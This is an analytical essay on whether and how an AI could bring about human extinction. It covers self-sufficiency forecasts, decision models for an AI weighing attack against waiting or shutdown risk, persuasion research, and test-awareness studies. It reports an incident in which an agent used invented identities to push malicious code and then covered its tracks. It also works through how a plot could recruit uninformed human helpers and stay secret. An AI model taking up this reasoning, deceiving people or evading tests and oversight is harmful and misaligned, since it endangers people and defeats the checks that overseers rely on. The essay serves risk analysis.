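Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. If a plague killed everyone in early 2036, she would expect AI to have a better than even chance of carrying on. Her estimate for the end of 2026 was 2.5 percent, according to Planned Obsolescence. In his debate with her, Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance of happening within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening. His median estimate was 50 years. If the chance were the same every year, Cotra's even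 odds within a decade would mean about 7 percent a year, and Lee's upper limit of 10 percent within two decades would mean about 0.5 percent a year.

Cotra's forecast relies on AI first speeding up its own development. She expects that within a couple of years AI will be able to continue AI research without people, if only slowly, and that a couple of years later it will contribute more than the human researchers. The resulting systems would probably need far less data than today's to learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and chip manufacturing. After that, according to her newsletter, self-sufficiency would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control.

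Lee's doubts are mostly about that last stage. He accepts that AI may have the necessary intelligence within ten years. But he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all the physical abilities of a person to the 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots he thinks the world would need. That first robot doesn't exist yet, and the slow spread of driverless taxis makes him expect further delays.

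Neither forecast comes from a detailed model of the industries involved. Cotra would like someone to map the whole production chain for AI, recording which tasks people still do at TSMC and in power stations and which machines do. If her forecast is right, the share of tasks done by people should shrink noticeably over the next few years.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

Lee's figure of 10 to 20 years would be too long if robots could build robot factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, who studies AI risk at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how quickly industry could expand once machines did all the work. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and separate tables that show how much equipment each industry holds.

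Let $x$ be the list of every industry's output, $A$ the inputs that each unit of output uses up, including worn-out equipment, and $B$ the equipment needed to produce it. If the economy reinvests everything that it doesn't use up, and all industries grow together at rate $g$, then

$$x = Ax + gBx.$$

With only one industry, this reduces to $g = (1-a)/b$. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs and requires 70 cents' worth of equipment. The growth rate is then 0.5/0.7, or 71 percent a year, and output doubles in about a year. Real economies grow much more slowly because they consume most of their output and extra machines are little use without workers to run them. In Binder's model, the workers are robots, which the economy produces like any other product.

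He estimates that American industry could also double roughly every year without new technology. Even if robots and computer chips cost ten times as much, the result would barely change, because they are a small part of total output. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so more expensive minerals wouldn't slow growth much either.

Others have proposed much faster rates. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson starts from the fact that factories can usually produce new equipment worth as much as themselves within weeks or months. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, predicts that the growth rate will rise as robots become cheaper to make. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and the natural resource limits that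 might prevent them.

| Estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Binder, everything reinvested | about one year |
| Binder, with construction delays | well under two years |
| Binder, half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| Binder, no fossil fuels | closer to two years than one |
| Overcoming Bias | about a month |
| Davidson and MacAskill, fastest case | about a week |

The energy needed to make solar panels is a good reason to doubt the fastest growth figures. A reader of *The industrial explosion* objected that a solar-powered factory can't copy itself until its panels have collected enough energy to make another set. If a panel takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, and all its output goes into making more panels, the number of panels doubles every eight months at best. To double every week, a panel would have to generate that energy in ten days.

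Binder's yearly doubling also describes an economy that is already automated. If AI that could do all human work arrived today, he expects electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. This is considerably faster than Lee's timetable, but Binder's forecast assumes an AI that doesn't exist yet and relies on people to build the first factories. In Forethought's first phase, AI likewise directs human workers, and machines copy themselves without help only in the second phase.

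For the maintainer condition, the weakest part of Binder's argument is his reply about tasks that machines can't do. If people had to do one task in 20, he argues, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. This is a good answer while there are people to do the task, but if everyone were dead, that one task could stop production altogether. A table of 402 industries is also too coarse to show where such tasks are, because it groups two quartz producers in one small town into a much larger category.

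### Machines the size of bacteria

A sufficiently advanced AI might avoid most of this supply chain. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* summarises the scenario associated with Yudkowsky, in which a superintelligence designs microscopic robots that copy themselves and build things atom by atom. The AI might get the first ones by ordering custom-made DNA. These robots would work without people, provide better computers than today's chips, and stay hidden until they killed everyone at once. According to the essay, obtaining the DNA would take a few weeks, and the first robots would need a few days to multiply.

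Microscopic machines that copy themselves could plausibly multiply to a large mass in a few days, if such machines can exist. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. A machine of that weight that copied itself every hour would become a ton of machines after 60 doublings, or two and a half days, if it had enough raw material and energy. Bacteria also show that something very small can make all of its own parts from common elements, but they don't show that an engineer could build something like that to run an AI.

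Cotra can imagine AI directing people and robots in laboratory research that leads to small, partly biological machines. Self-sufficient AI might arrive that way before there were enough ordinary robots, and she finds it hard to argue that this is very unlikely. Lee agrees that enough smart AIs would probably find a way eventually, but thinks it could require an entirely different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

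They disagree about how far intelligence can replace experiment. Yudkowsky's scenario requires the AI to calculate the right DNA sequences in advance. If they were slightly wrong, it would have to test them, see how they failed and try again. If each attempt took a week, 500 attempts in succession would take almost ten years. A smarter AI would need fewer attempts and could run many at once, but it couldn't make cells grow or chemicals react much faster than they do. Nobody knows how many attempts it would need, because nobody has built a machine like this.

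The essay that summarises Yudkowsky's scenario argues that AI could cause human extinction without it. Many people find both superintelligence and nanotechnology improbable, and the combination even more so. The essay therefore assumes that neither is possible and describes an AI that secretly takes power in one country, builds robots there that can run an economy, and then attacks everyone else with existing kinds of weapons. Both scenarios involve infrastructure that works without people, which the essay considers essential if an AI is to kill everyone and then keep the planet for itself.

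This removes one improbable assumption but requires a great deal of construction. The essay describes chip fabs as the main difficulty and gives a rough guess of around a year for the whole build-up, although the robotic economy would have to grow to about the size of the world economy. Evertiq reports that moving the whole chip supply chain into one country is virtually unfeasible without huge investment and many years of coordination. In Binder's model, production would take several years just to double, with everyone building in the open. The essay's AI would also have to hide its factories, preferably underground, where solar panels don't work.

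## Whether an AI would attack the people it depends on

Nobody has built an industry that can run AI without people, so an AI that killed everyone today would probably soon stop running too. In a reply to Yudkowsky, AI Impacts concludes that an AI with long-term aims would avoid this. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts argues that both sides can lose a conflict, since an AI that still depends on people would also destroy itself by killing everyone.

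Depending on people gives an AI a reason to wait until machines can replace them, but no reason to spare them after that. Cotra likewise writes in Planned Obsolescence that AIs would have to become self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would destroy themselves too.

### Objections to the argument

An AI that killed everyone might work out how to run the power stations and factories afterwards, but AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be confident of this without trying, so it would be risking its future on untested skills. Good robot hands wouldn't solve the problem, since most people have good hands and still find a new trade hard to learn. This is a sound argument against assuming that the AI could be sure of success. But a risk can be worth taking if the alternative is worse, and the post doesn't compare the two.

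The AI could also test its skills before attacking. AI Impacts thinks people would notice, because it is much easier to see that an AI is making chips or maintaining its own grid than to tell whether it is lying about its aims. This reply is the weakest, because it assumes that people who noticed would object, whereas Cotra expects companies to race to hand this work to AI. The owners of a chip factory run by AI would consider it a success and pay for the tests themselves. AI Impacts does consider that people might ask an AI to prove it could rebuild itself, for example by designing self-replicating spacecraft, and calls this obviously dangerous, but the danger of automating a power station is much less obvious.

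The AI might also force or persuade the experts to keep working until it has learned what they know. AI Impacts accepts that this could work, but thinks it would be hard because the AI would need all the relevant people, who live in many countries, to cooperate. This is a good objection if the AI has already attacked and people know it. Before an attack, engineers keep a power station running because it is their job, so the AI wouldn't need to force or persuade them.

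Finally, an AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that long-term aims would give an AI a reason to seize resources and remove obstacles. An AI without such aims would have less reason to protect itself, but also less reason to kill anyone. This answer doesn't cover aims that extinction itself would satisfy. For example, an AI told to minimise future human-caused warming could do so by killing everyone, and it wouldn't need to exist afterwards. AI Impacts concedes that murder-suicide happens among people and that the risk deserves attention. Even a suicidal AI would have to keep running until no survivors were left.

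These replies mostly assume an AI that plans sensibly. Readers discuss this assumption in comments on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a copy of the post on another forum ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). One argues that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would presumably have secured its independence already, and would be unlikely to overlook its own power supply. Another worries about an AI capable enough to do great harm but not to protect its own interests. This commenter imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment in which someone told an AI agent to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI and seizes much of the world's computing, communications and power. When it later needs maintenance, nobody is there to do it.

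A reckless AI like this could arrive sooner than a careful one, and the risk of destroying itself wouldn't deter it. But killing everyone requires patience and thoroughness, and an AI that overlooked its own need for electricity would probably miss people on remote islands too.

### Rebuilding afterwards

Other participants in the online debate doubt that an AI would need everything in place before it attacked. They argue that it could attack without a chip factory if it was confident it could build one before its existing chips wore out. Until then, it could use stockpiles, more efficient software, and fuel saved by cutting off homes and offices. They say it would need only one working site to start from. One participant compares the plan to chemotherapy, which is an option even though nobody considers it ideal.

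Byrnes, who proposed the thought experiment about one chip and a solar panel, has a related criticism of the AI Impacts post. He accepts that a power-seeking AI would need the Earth to stay habitable for people for more than zero days, and thinks the interesting question is how many more. But he sees no effort in the post to "think from the AI's perspective", which would mean imagining being the AI and really wanting to solve these problems. He thinks the post therefore misses obvious partial solutions and overstates the difficulties.

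The complaint is fair, because the post describes what would break but includes little about how a clever engineer would fix it. However, Byrnes's method has the opposite bias, since it is easy to imagine a repair that would fail in practice. The grid would probably fail within about a day, and nobody knows how small an industry that makes its own chips could be. An AI that considered both points would find it hard to be confident that it could survive without people.

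An AI might still have a reason to attack early, because while it waited, people could shut it down or a company could release a rival AI with different aims. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, gives preventing competing AIs as an example of why an AI might kill people deliberately. The AI would have to weigh the risk of failing to rebuild after an attack against the risk of losing its chance by waiting.

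### Acting now or waiting

A simple model shows how these risks trade off. Suppose the AI gets one attempt and values only one outcome, in which the attack succeeds and the AI then becomes self-sufficient. Let $k$ be the chance that an attack succeeds today and $r$ the chance that the AI becomes self-sufficient afterwards. Let $k'$ and $r'$ be the same chances at a later date, and $d$ the chance that something stops the AI in the meantime. Acting now is worth $kr$ and waiting is worth $(1-d)\,k'r'$, so waiting is better if

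$$d < 1 - \frac{kr}{k'r'}.$$

With the invented values $k = k' = 0.8$, $r = 0.1$ and $r' = 0.9$, acting now is worth 0.08, and waiting is better unless $d$ exceeds about 0.89. If $r$ rises to 0.4, the threshold falls to about 0.56. The critics of AI Impacts therefore don't have to show that an AI would probably manage to rebuild, because a moderate chance is enough to make an AI that considers waiting risky much more dangerous.

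Since $d$ covers the whole wait, it also matters how long the wait is. If the risk is the same every year, the AI does better to wait only while the yearly risk stays below these limits:

| | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the whole wait | 89% | 56% |
| Limit per year, 10-year wait | 20% | 8% |
| Limit per year, 50-year wait | 4% | 2% |

The two waits roughly match Cotra's and Lee's forecasts for self-sufficient AI. Lee's slower timetable is only partly reassuring, because an AI that faced a 5 percent risk of shutdown each year would do better to attack at once than to wait 50 years, even with $r = 0.1$. It would have an 8 percent chance of getting what it wanted, and people would have an 80 percent chance of losing. In most cases both sides would be destroyed.

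The assumption that $k$ equals $k'$ favours an early attack. An AI whose computers failed couldn't pursue the survivors, so $k$ should usually be low when $r$ is low. If $k$ and $r$ were both 0.1 today, the threshold would rise to about 0.99.

The model also omits a lot. It treats $d$ as fixed, although an AI that was openly building robots might alarm people and one that did useful work might reassure them. The AI might misjudge all five numbers. It might also lose something by waiting even if nobody stopped it. The model includes only two options, but the AI could also live peacefully with people or take control while they kept working. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that the AI would be in no hurry after a takeover, when $d$ might be close to zero.

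Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches a more alarming result by concentrating on shutdown. In this model the AI earns one unit of reward for every time step in which it runs. It values each step at a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, and people shut it down with probability $p$ per step. If it never confronts them, it can expect

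$$V_{peace} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

If it confronts them immediately, it pays a cost $C$ once and is then safe forever, which is worth

$$V_{confront} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - C.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step ($p = 0.01$), peace is worth about 50 steps of reward to the AI, and confrontation is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses by confronting people. Even at this low risk, the AI gains from confrontation unless that loss exceeds about 49 steps of reward.

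Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds and that an AI gains nothing by delay, and notes that the analysis would be more complex if the AI grew more capable over time. Neither assumption holds in the self-destruction argument. If the AI had only the 8 percent chance of success from the earlier example, and got nothing if it failed, the expected value of attacking would fall from 99 to about 8, far less than the 50 it could expect from peace. Even if attacking carried no penalty of its own, it would then be worthwhile only if the risk of shutdown exceeded about 12 percent per step. While an AI depends on people, that dependence can therefore outweigh a strong motive to avoid shutdown.

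### Where an aim of extinction could come from

Both models take it for granted that the AI has something to gain from an attack. RAND's first condition is an aim that leads to extinction, and such an aim could have several sources. According to Axios, experts generally worry about two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either turn AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, make finer distinctions by asking who, if anyone, intends to kill. They give a story for each answer:

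| Who intends to kill | What happens |
|---|---|
| Nobody | solar panels and machinery replace farmland, and people starve |
| States | automated drone forces answer each border violation with a larger one, until there is a world war |
| Institutions | a robotics company under attack from governments releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine |
| Individuals | small groups rehearse killing everyone in simulated worlds, then do it |
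| AI | AI rulers build an economy that doesn't need people, then use living things as fuel and building material |

Critch and Tsimerman present these as possibilities to avoid and don't estimate how likely they are. Their term "omnicide" also includes the death of almost everyone, so some of the stories may not end in extinction.

The simplest way for an AI to acquire the aim of killing everyone is for a person to give it that aim deliberately. Critch and Tsimerman suggest that someone might want to punish humanity for past evils, end human suffering, make way for AI or feel powerful. Such a person would need the AI to survive only long enough to kill everyone, so the argument that the AI would be destroying itself offers little protection. States and companies usually want to survive. In Critch and Tsimerman's stories about them, nobody in charge wants extinction, but an intention to kill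 some people leads to the deaths of nearly everyone. In one story, a robotics company expects its vaccine to protect its staff and give it bargaining power, but the bargaining fails.

An AI could also acquire the aim without anyone choosing it. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explain that training automatically sets hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers inside a model, and that nobody can adjust these by hand to give it a particular goal. They cite models that lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. This is good evidence that training can produce unwanted behaviour, but such behaviour is far from a lasting aim that would justify killing everyone.

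Critch and Tsimerman's story about AI supplies a possible link. A system that runs a social media service realises that people might switch it off, or might die in a disaster and leave it without electricity, so it seeks more skills and control. The AIs that come to power keep the surviving humans comfortable and kill them only after building a robot economy, much as AI Impacts would predict. In all of Critch and Tsimerman's stories except the one about individuals, machines can largely support themselves before the mass killing begins. Critch and Tsimerman wanted to describe who might kill humanity, and they mostly assumed that RAND's maintainer condition was already met.

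Killing could also be a side effect of another aim. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI that didn't care about people at all would destroy them. People need farmland, water and breathable air, and an AI that wanted the land for solar panels could starve them without wanting anyone to die. Vermeer's claim in Scientific American that extinction couldn't happen by accident applies to RAND's three scenarios, but it doesn't obviously apply to an industry that keeps expanding. If such an industry expanded until no people were left, it would have to run without them, so the AI would still need to be independent of people even if it didn't aim to kill them. People would also have to lose the power to stop the expansion first. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, people protest, but by then robots greatly outnumber them and do nearly all the work.

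### Cooperation and avoidance

A misaligned AI might find it easier to work with people or avoid them than to attack them. It could earn money through remote work, pay for its own servers and live quietly on the internet, and it would then depend on human society continuing. Different species often cooperate or avoid each other. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People and jellyfish can hurt each other but mostly avoid contact. Greater intelligence would make it easier for an AI to kill people, but also to cooperate with them or avoid them, so we can't tell from its intelligence alone which it would choose.

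These examples show that conflicting interests needn't lead to a fight to the death. But they are a poor guide to how often an AI would choose peace, because humans have also wiped out many rainforest species just by using the land. Cooperation lasts most reliably when each side provides something the other can't easily replace. People provide maintenance, but good enough robots would make them replaceable. A reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* expects that a greedy AI's easiest route to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some humans around, possibly for generations. Those humans could be a small fraction of the people alive today.

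Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, are pessimistic about what would happen by default. They expect conflicting goals to put people and misaligned AIs in strategic competition. *AI Rights for Human Safety* models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses an alternative called an assurance game or stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation pays more than domination. With made-up payoffs for the AI, the games look like this:

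| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: AI keeps the peace | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: AI attacks | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game: AI keeps the peace | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game: AI attacks | 3 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the AI gains one point by attacking, whether or not people attack. In the assurance game, it should keep the peace if it thinks people are more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Dependence on people reduces what an AI can gain by attacking them, so it could turn the dilemma into an assurance game. As robots improved, the AI would need people less, its gain from attacking would rise, and the dilemma could return.

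*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject* finds even the assurance game too simple, because each side moves only once and people can't show that they are willing to cooperate. In a longer relationship, each side could build trust or punish a betrayal. But the paper argues that AI development currently lacks the basis for this, because even developers can't see what an AI values, an AI has no reason to believe that people care about its welfare, and it has no recourse if people break an agreement.

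Giving AIs legal rights might make them less likely to attack people. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that the right kind of rights could change the incentives enough to avoid conflict. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI's main reason for a takeover would be people's ability to turn it off. It proposes giving AIs permanent legal ownership of their weights (the numbers that define a model) and of the computers they need, with further rights as trust grows on both sides. An AI with nothing to fear from people would then have no need for a violent takeover and would lose by attempting one.

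This would weaken the motive in Saklakov's model, where an AI gains from confrontation only by ending the risk of shutdown. In the choice model, it would make an immediate attack less attractive, because a lower $d$ favours waiting. But it would also make preparing a later attack safer, and an AI that owned its computers would be closer to doing without people. *Against Coercion* argues that AIs would stay loyal after receiving their rights partly because they would still need the law to protect them from one another. That gives AIs a reason to keep some legal order among themselves, but it doesn't explain why they would keep including people in it once they no longer needed them.

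## Persuading people to help and keeping the plan hidden

An AI that attacked before robots could replace people would need some people's help. RAND's last condition combines this need with the need for secrecy. The two needs conflict because anyone the AI approaches could report it, and people are harder to persuade when the AI has to hide its real reasons.

### Four ways to borrow a pair of hands

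Suppose a valve jams shut at a waterworks and the AI running the pumps has no robot there to open it. The AI could persuade a technician that the valve should be open, pay a contractor who doesn't ask why, or impersonate the manager and order the job. It could also falsify a pressure reading so that the technician opens the valve as part of her normal work.

Each of these methods can fail. The technician might change her mind after talking to a colleague, and the contractor might take the money and still tell someone. A phone call to the manager would expose the impersonation, as a second gauge would the false reading. Human fraudsters have the same problems, but an AI could try many more people at once and lose little when one of them refused.

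Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, classify recruiting human helpers and getting into restricted software as ways for an AI to acquire resources without permission. They define deception to include leaving out key information as well as making false statements. By that definition, an AI could deceive its helpers just by not telling them what the work was for.

### How persuasive AI is

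Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The effects below are shifts in opinion compared with that group.

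| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

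The AI seems to have won by writing more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had made things up. People's failure to notice falsehoods may be more useful to an AI that needs a cover story than its lead over debaters.

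The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with an AI or one of 18 professional fundraisers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects didn't last. The researchers contacted everyone again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the policies, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence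 on moral judgements lasted at least two weeks, but that is short compared with a project that takes years. An AI could keep talking to its helpers, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it.

Older research found no advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. AI and human persuaders differed in persuasiveness by 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The review is a poor guide to current chatbots because the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single fixed message, so the AI could not answer objections or add more claims. But the results varied widely between studies, which suggests that success depends heavily on the setting, and no one has studied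 a setting much like a secret plot.

Hiding an attempt to persuade can also make it less effective. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had chatbots steer shoppers towards sponsored products, which made up one in five of those on display. More than half of the shoppers chose a sponsored product even after a warning that the chatbot would promote some products. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to conceal its intent, the share fell to 40.7 percent, still about twice what chance would produce. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment in the United Kingdom, found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade also makes it less persuasive. An AI that persuaded gently to avoid suspicion would therefore win over fewer people, and an AI whose intent people had discovered might too.

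### Deception on the live internet

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to persuade a real person to help it while hiding what it was doing. This happened during a set of 122 AISI test runs, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. AISI had given the seven models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure what the models could do at their best. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they aren't independent events.

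In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Another agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

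The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these runs in real time, and it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

It is hard to tell what the agent thought it was doing, and AISI can't say when it understood that the people were real. AISI's analysis so far has found that in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its instructions. In others, it exceeded them even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

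Experts disagree about how significant this incident is. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the tools to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI, wants people to take the incident extremely seriously. He doubts that the behaviour comes from one company's training, because similar behaviour has appeared at several developers with billions of dollars of incentive to prevent it. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames the testers for not monitoring their agents.

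Mitchell's explanation works well for the attack on the software, since the agent's task was to hack, but less well for the invented identities, because the task didn't require the agent to deceive anyone outside the test. Still, the agent was trying to finish an assignment and had no long-term plan against the people it deceived. Axios reports that experts generally agree today's chatbots aren't plotting to end the world.

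The maintainer who refused the agent was an expert whose job was to check contributions from strangers, and the agent was asking for something an expert could examine. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, by contrast, were paid to have a conversation and lost at most £1 if they gave in. Banks, laboratories and chemical plants also employ people to check requests, so an AI would probably do worse there than with survey participants. However, one refusal isn't enough to show how often such people would say no.

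### Whether models know they are being tested

Developers mostly look for hidden aims by testing their models, which works only if a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models were asked to classify 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

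These scores show what models can do when asked, but not whether a model would wonder unprompted if it was being tested, or behave differently as a result. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes some evidence on both points. Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs that it thought it was being tested in about 26 percent of the problems in one coding benchmark and 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive behaviour, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was being tested, and less often when they added such reasoning.

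The second result means that a good test score can be misleading. Let $P_T$ be the rate of some bad behaviour in tests and $P_D$ the rate in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference the evaluation differential:

$$ED = P_T - P_D.$$

In their invented example, a developer finds scheming in 5 percent of tests and claims that the rate in real use is at most 10 percent. If recognising the test lowers the model's scheming rate by 20 percentage points, then $ED = -0.20$ and the real rate is $0.05 + 0.20$, or 25 percent. Running the same test more often wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model would recognise the extra runs too.

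A hostile AI would need to be much better at recognising tests than these models are. Suppose a model met equal numbers of coding-benchmark problems and real conversations, with the recognition rates that Anthropic found. Whenever it saw no sign of a test, the chance that it was in one anyway would be about

$$\frac{0.74}{0.74+0.99} \approx 0.43.$$

The AI couldn't assume it was safe to act just because nobody seemed suspicious. It could also give itself away by accident. If it had a 1 percent chance of doing so in each test, its chance of getting through 500 independent tests without being caught would be less than 1 percent. It could avoid this by behaving well until a real opportunity arose, since it would then need to recognise only the opportunity and not the tests. But until then it would make no progress on any part of the plan that people might object to.

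### From a donation to a conspiracy

Current AI can change opinions, raise small donations and make up identities. But a plan to wipe out humanity would require people to do skilled work for months or years, at great risk to themselves if they knew its purpose, while colleagues, relatives and inspectors asked questions. Shifting someone's view by 13 points on a 100-point scale, on a policy that ordinary people already disagree about, is very different from getting them to help kill everyone they know. The debaters also weren't there to reply, whereas in a real dispute a helper with doubts could ask another person or another AI.

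An AI wouldn't have to persuade the average person, though. It could approach many people and work with the few who agreed, which would make the average effects in the experiments less relevant. But the people who refused could report it. If one person in 1,000 agreed to help, recruiting 100 helpers would mean approaching about 100,000 people, and 99,900 of them would refuse. Even if each of those had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting the approach to someone who took it seriously, the chance that none of them did would be about 1 in 22,000. The AI could reduce the risk of being reported by choosing more carefully whom to approach or by asking for something that sounded innocent.

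The people who do join are a risk too. If each of $n$ informed participants independently exposes the plan with probability $p$, it stays secret with probability

$$S = (1-p)^n.$$

| Informed participants | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.37 |

With $p = 0.001$, each participant is 99.9 percent reliable, which is probably generous for people who know they are helping to cause human extinction. Even so, a conspiracy of 1,000 people would probably fail, and one of 10,000 would almost certainly fail. If $p$ is instead an annual risk, 1,000 people keeping the secret for ten years are as likely to fail as 10,000 keeping it for one. RAND's greenhouse-gas scenario might take ten years.

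The formula holds only if people act independently, which they often don't. Suppose $p$ is equally likely to be 0, because all the helpers are completely loyal, or 0.002, because the AI has misjudged them all. The average is still 0.001, but the probability that a plan with 10,000 informed participants stays secret rises from 0.00005 to about 0.5. A shared belief or fear could have this effect. People might also not believe an informer who said that an AI planned to kill everyone. The AI's own copies can expose the plan too. If a million copies knew about it and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of revealing it, the probability of secrecy would again be 0.37. But copies of one model are likely to share the same loyalties and mistakes, so they are even less independent than people.

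### Helpers who don't know the purpose

The best reply to the calculation is that most helpers wouldn't need to know what they were helping with. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could ask a tiny part of the population to make weapons, "possibly for a bogus reason". It was describing an AI that had already taken control, but the point also applies before a takeover. Workers at a chemical plant, for example, make what is ordered and rarely meet the final customer.

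An AI may also need fewer informed people than human conspirators do. A human leader has to share at least part of a plan with trusted deputies, because one person can't supervise thousands. An AI could use copies of itself as deputies. In Scientific American, OpenAI researchers describe agents that shared assignments with one another for weeks and resumed after the company deleted their message board. If the AI did all the planning and divided the physical work into ordinary jobs, the number of informed people could be zero, and the formula would give no risk of exposure.

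That would be too optimistic for the AI, because people can work things out. With $m$ uninformed helpers, each of whom has a probability $q$ of discovering the purpose and exposing it, the formula becomes

$$S = (1-p)^n(1-q)^m.$$

With 10 informed people at $p = 0.001$ and 10,000 uninformed ones at $q = 0.0001$, the plan stays secret with probability 0.36, compared with 0.00005 if all the workers knew. Keeping workers uninformed therefore helps the AI greatly, but a large workforce still puts the plan at risk. The value of $q$ would depend on the job. Someone who fills tanks with an industrial gas has little reason for suspicion, whereas a biologist is trained to recognise a dangerous pathogen. People can also refuse to help without guessing the purpose. The software maintainer didn't need to know about AISI's test to see that the code was malicious.

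### Activity that is visible from outside

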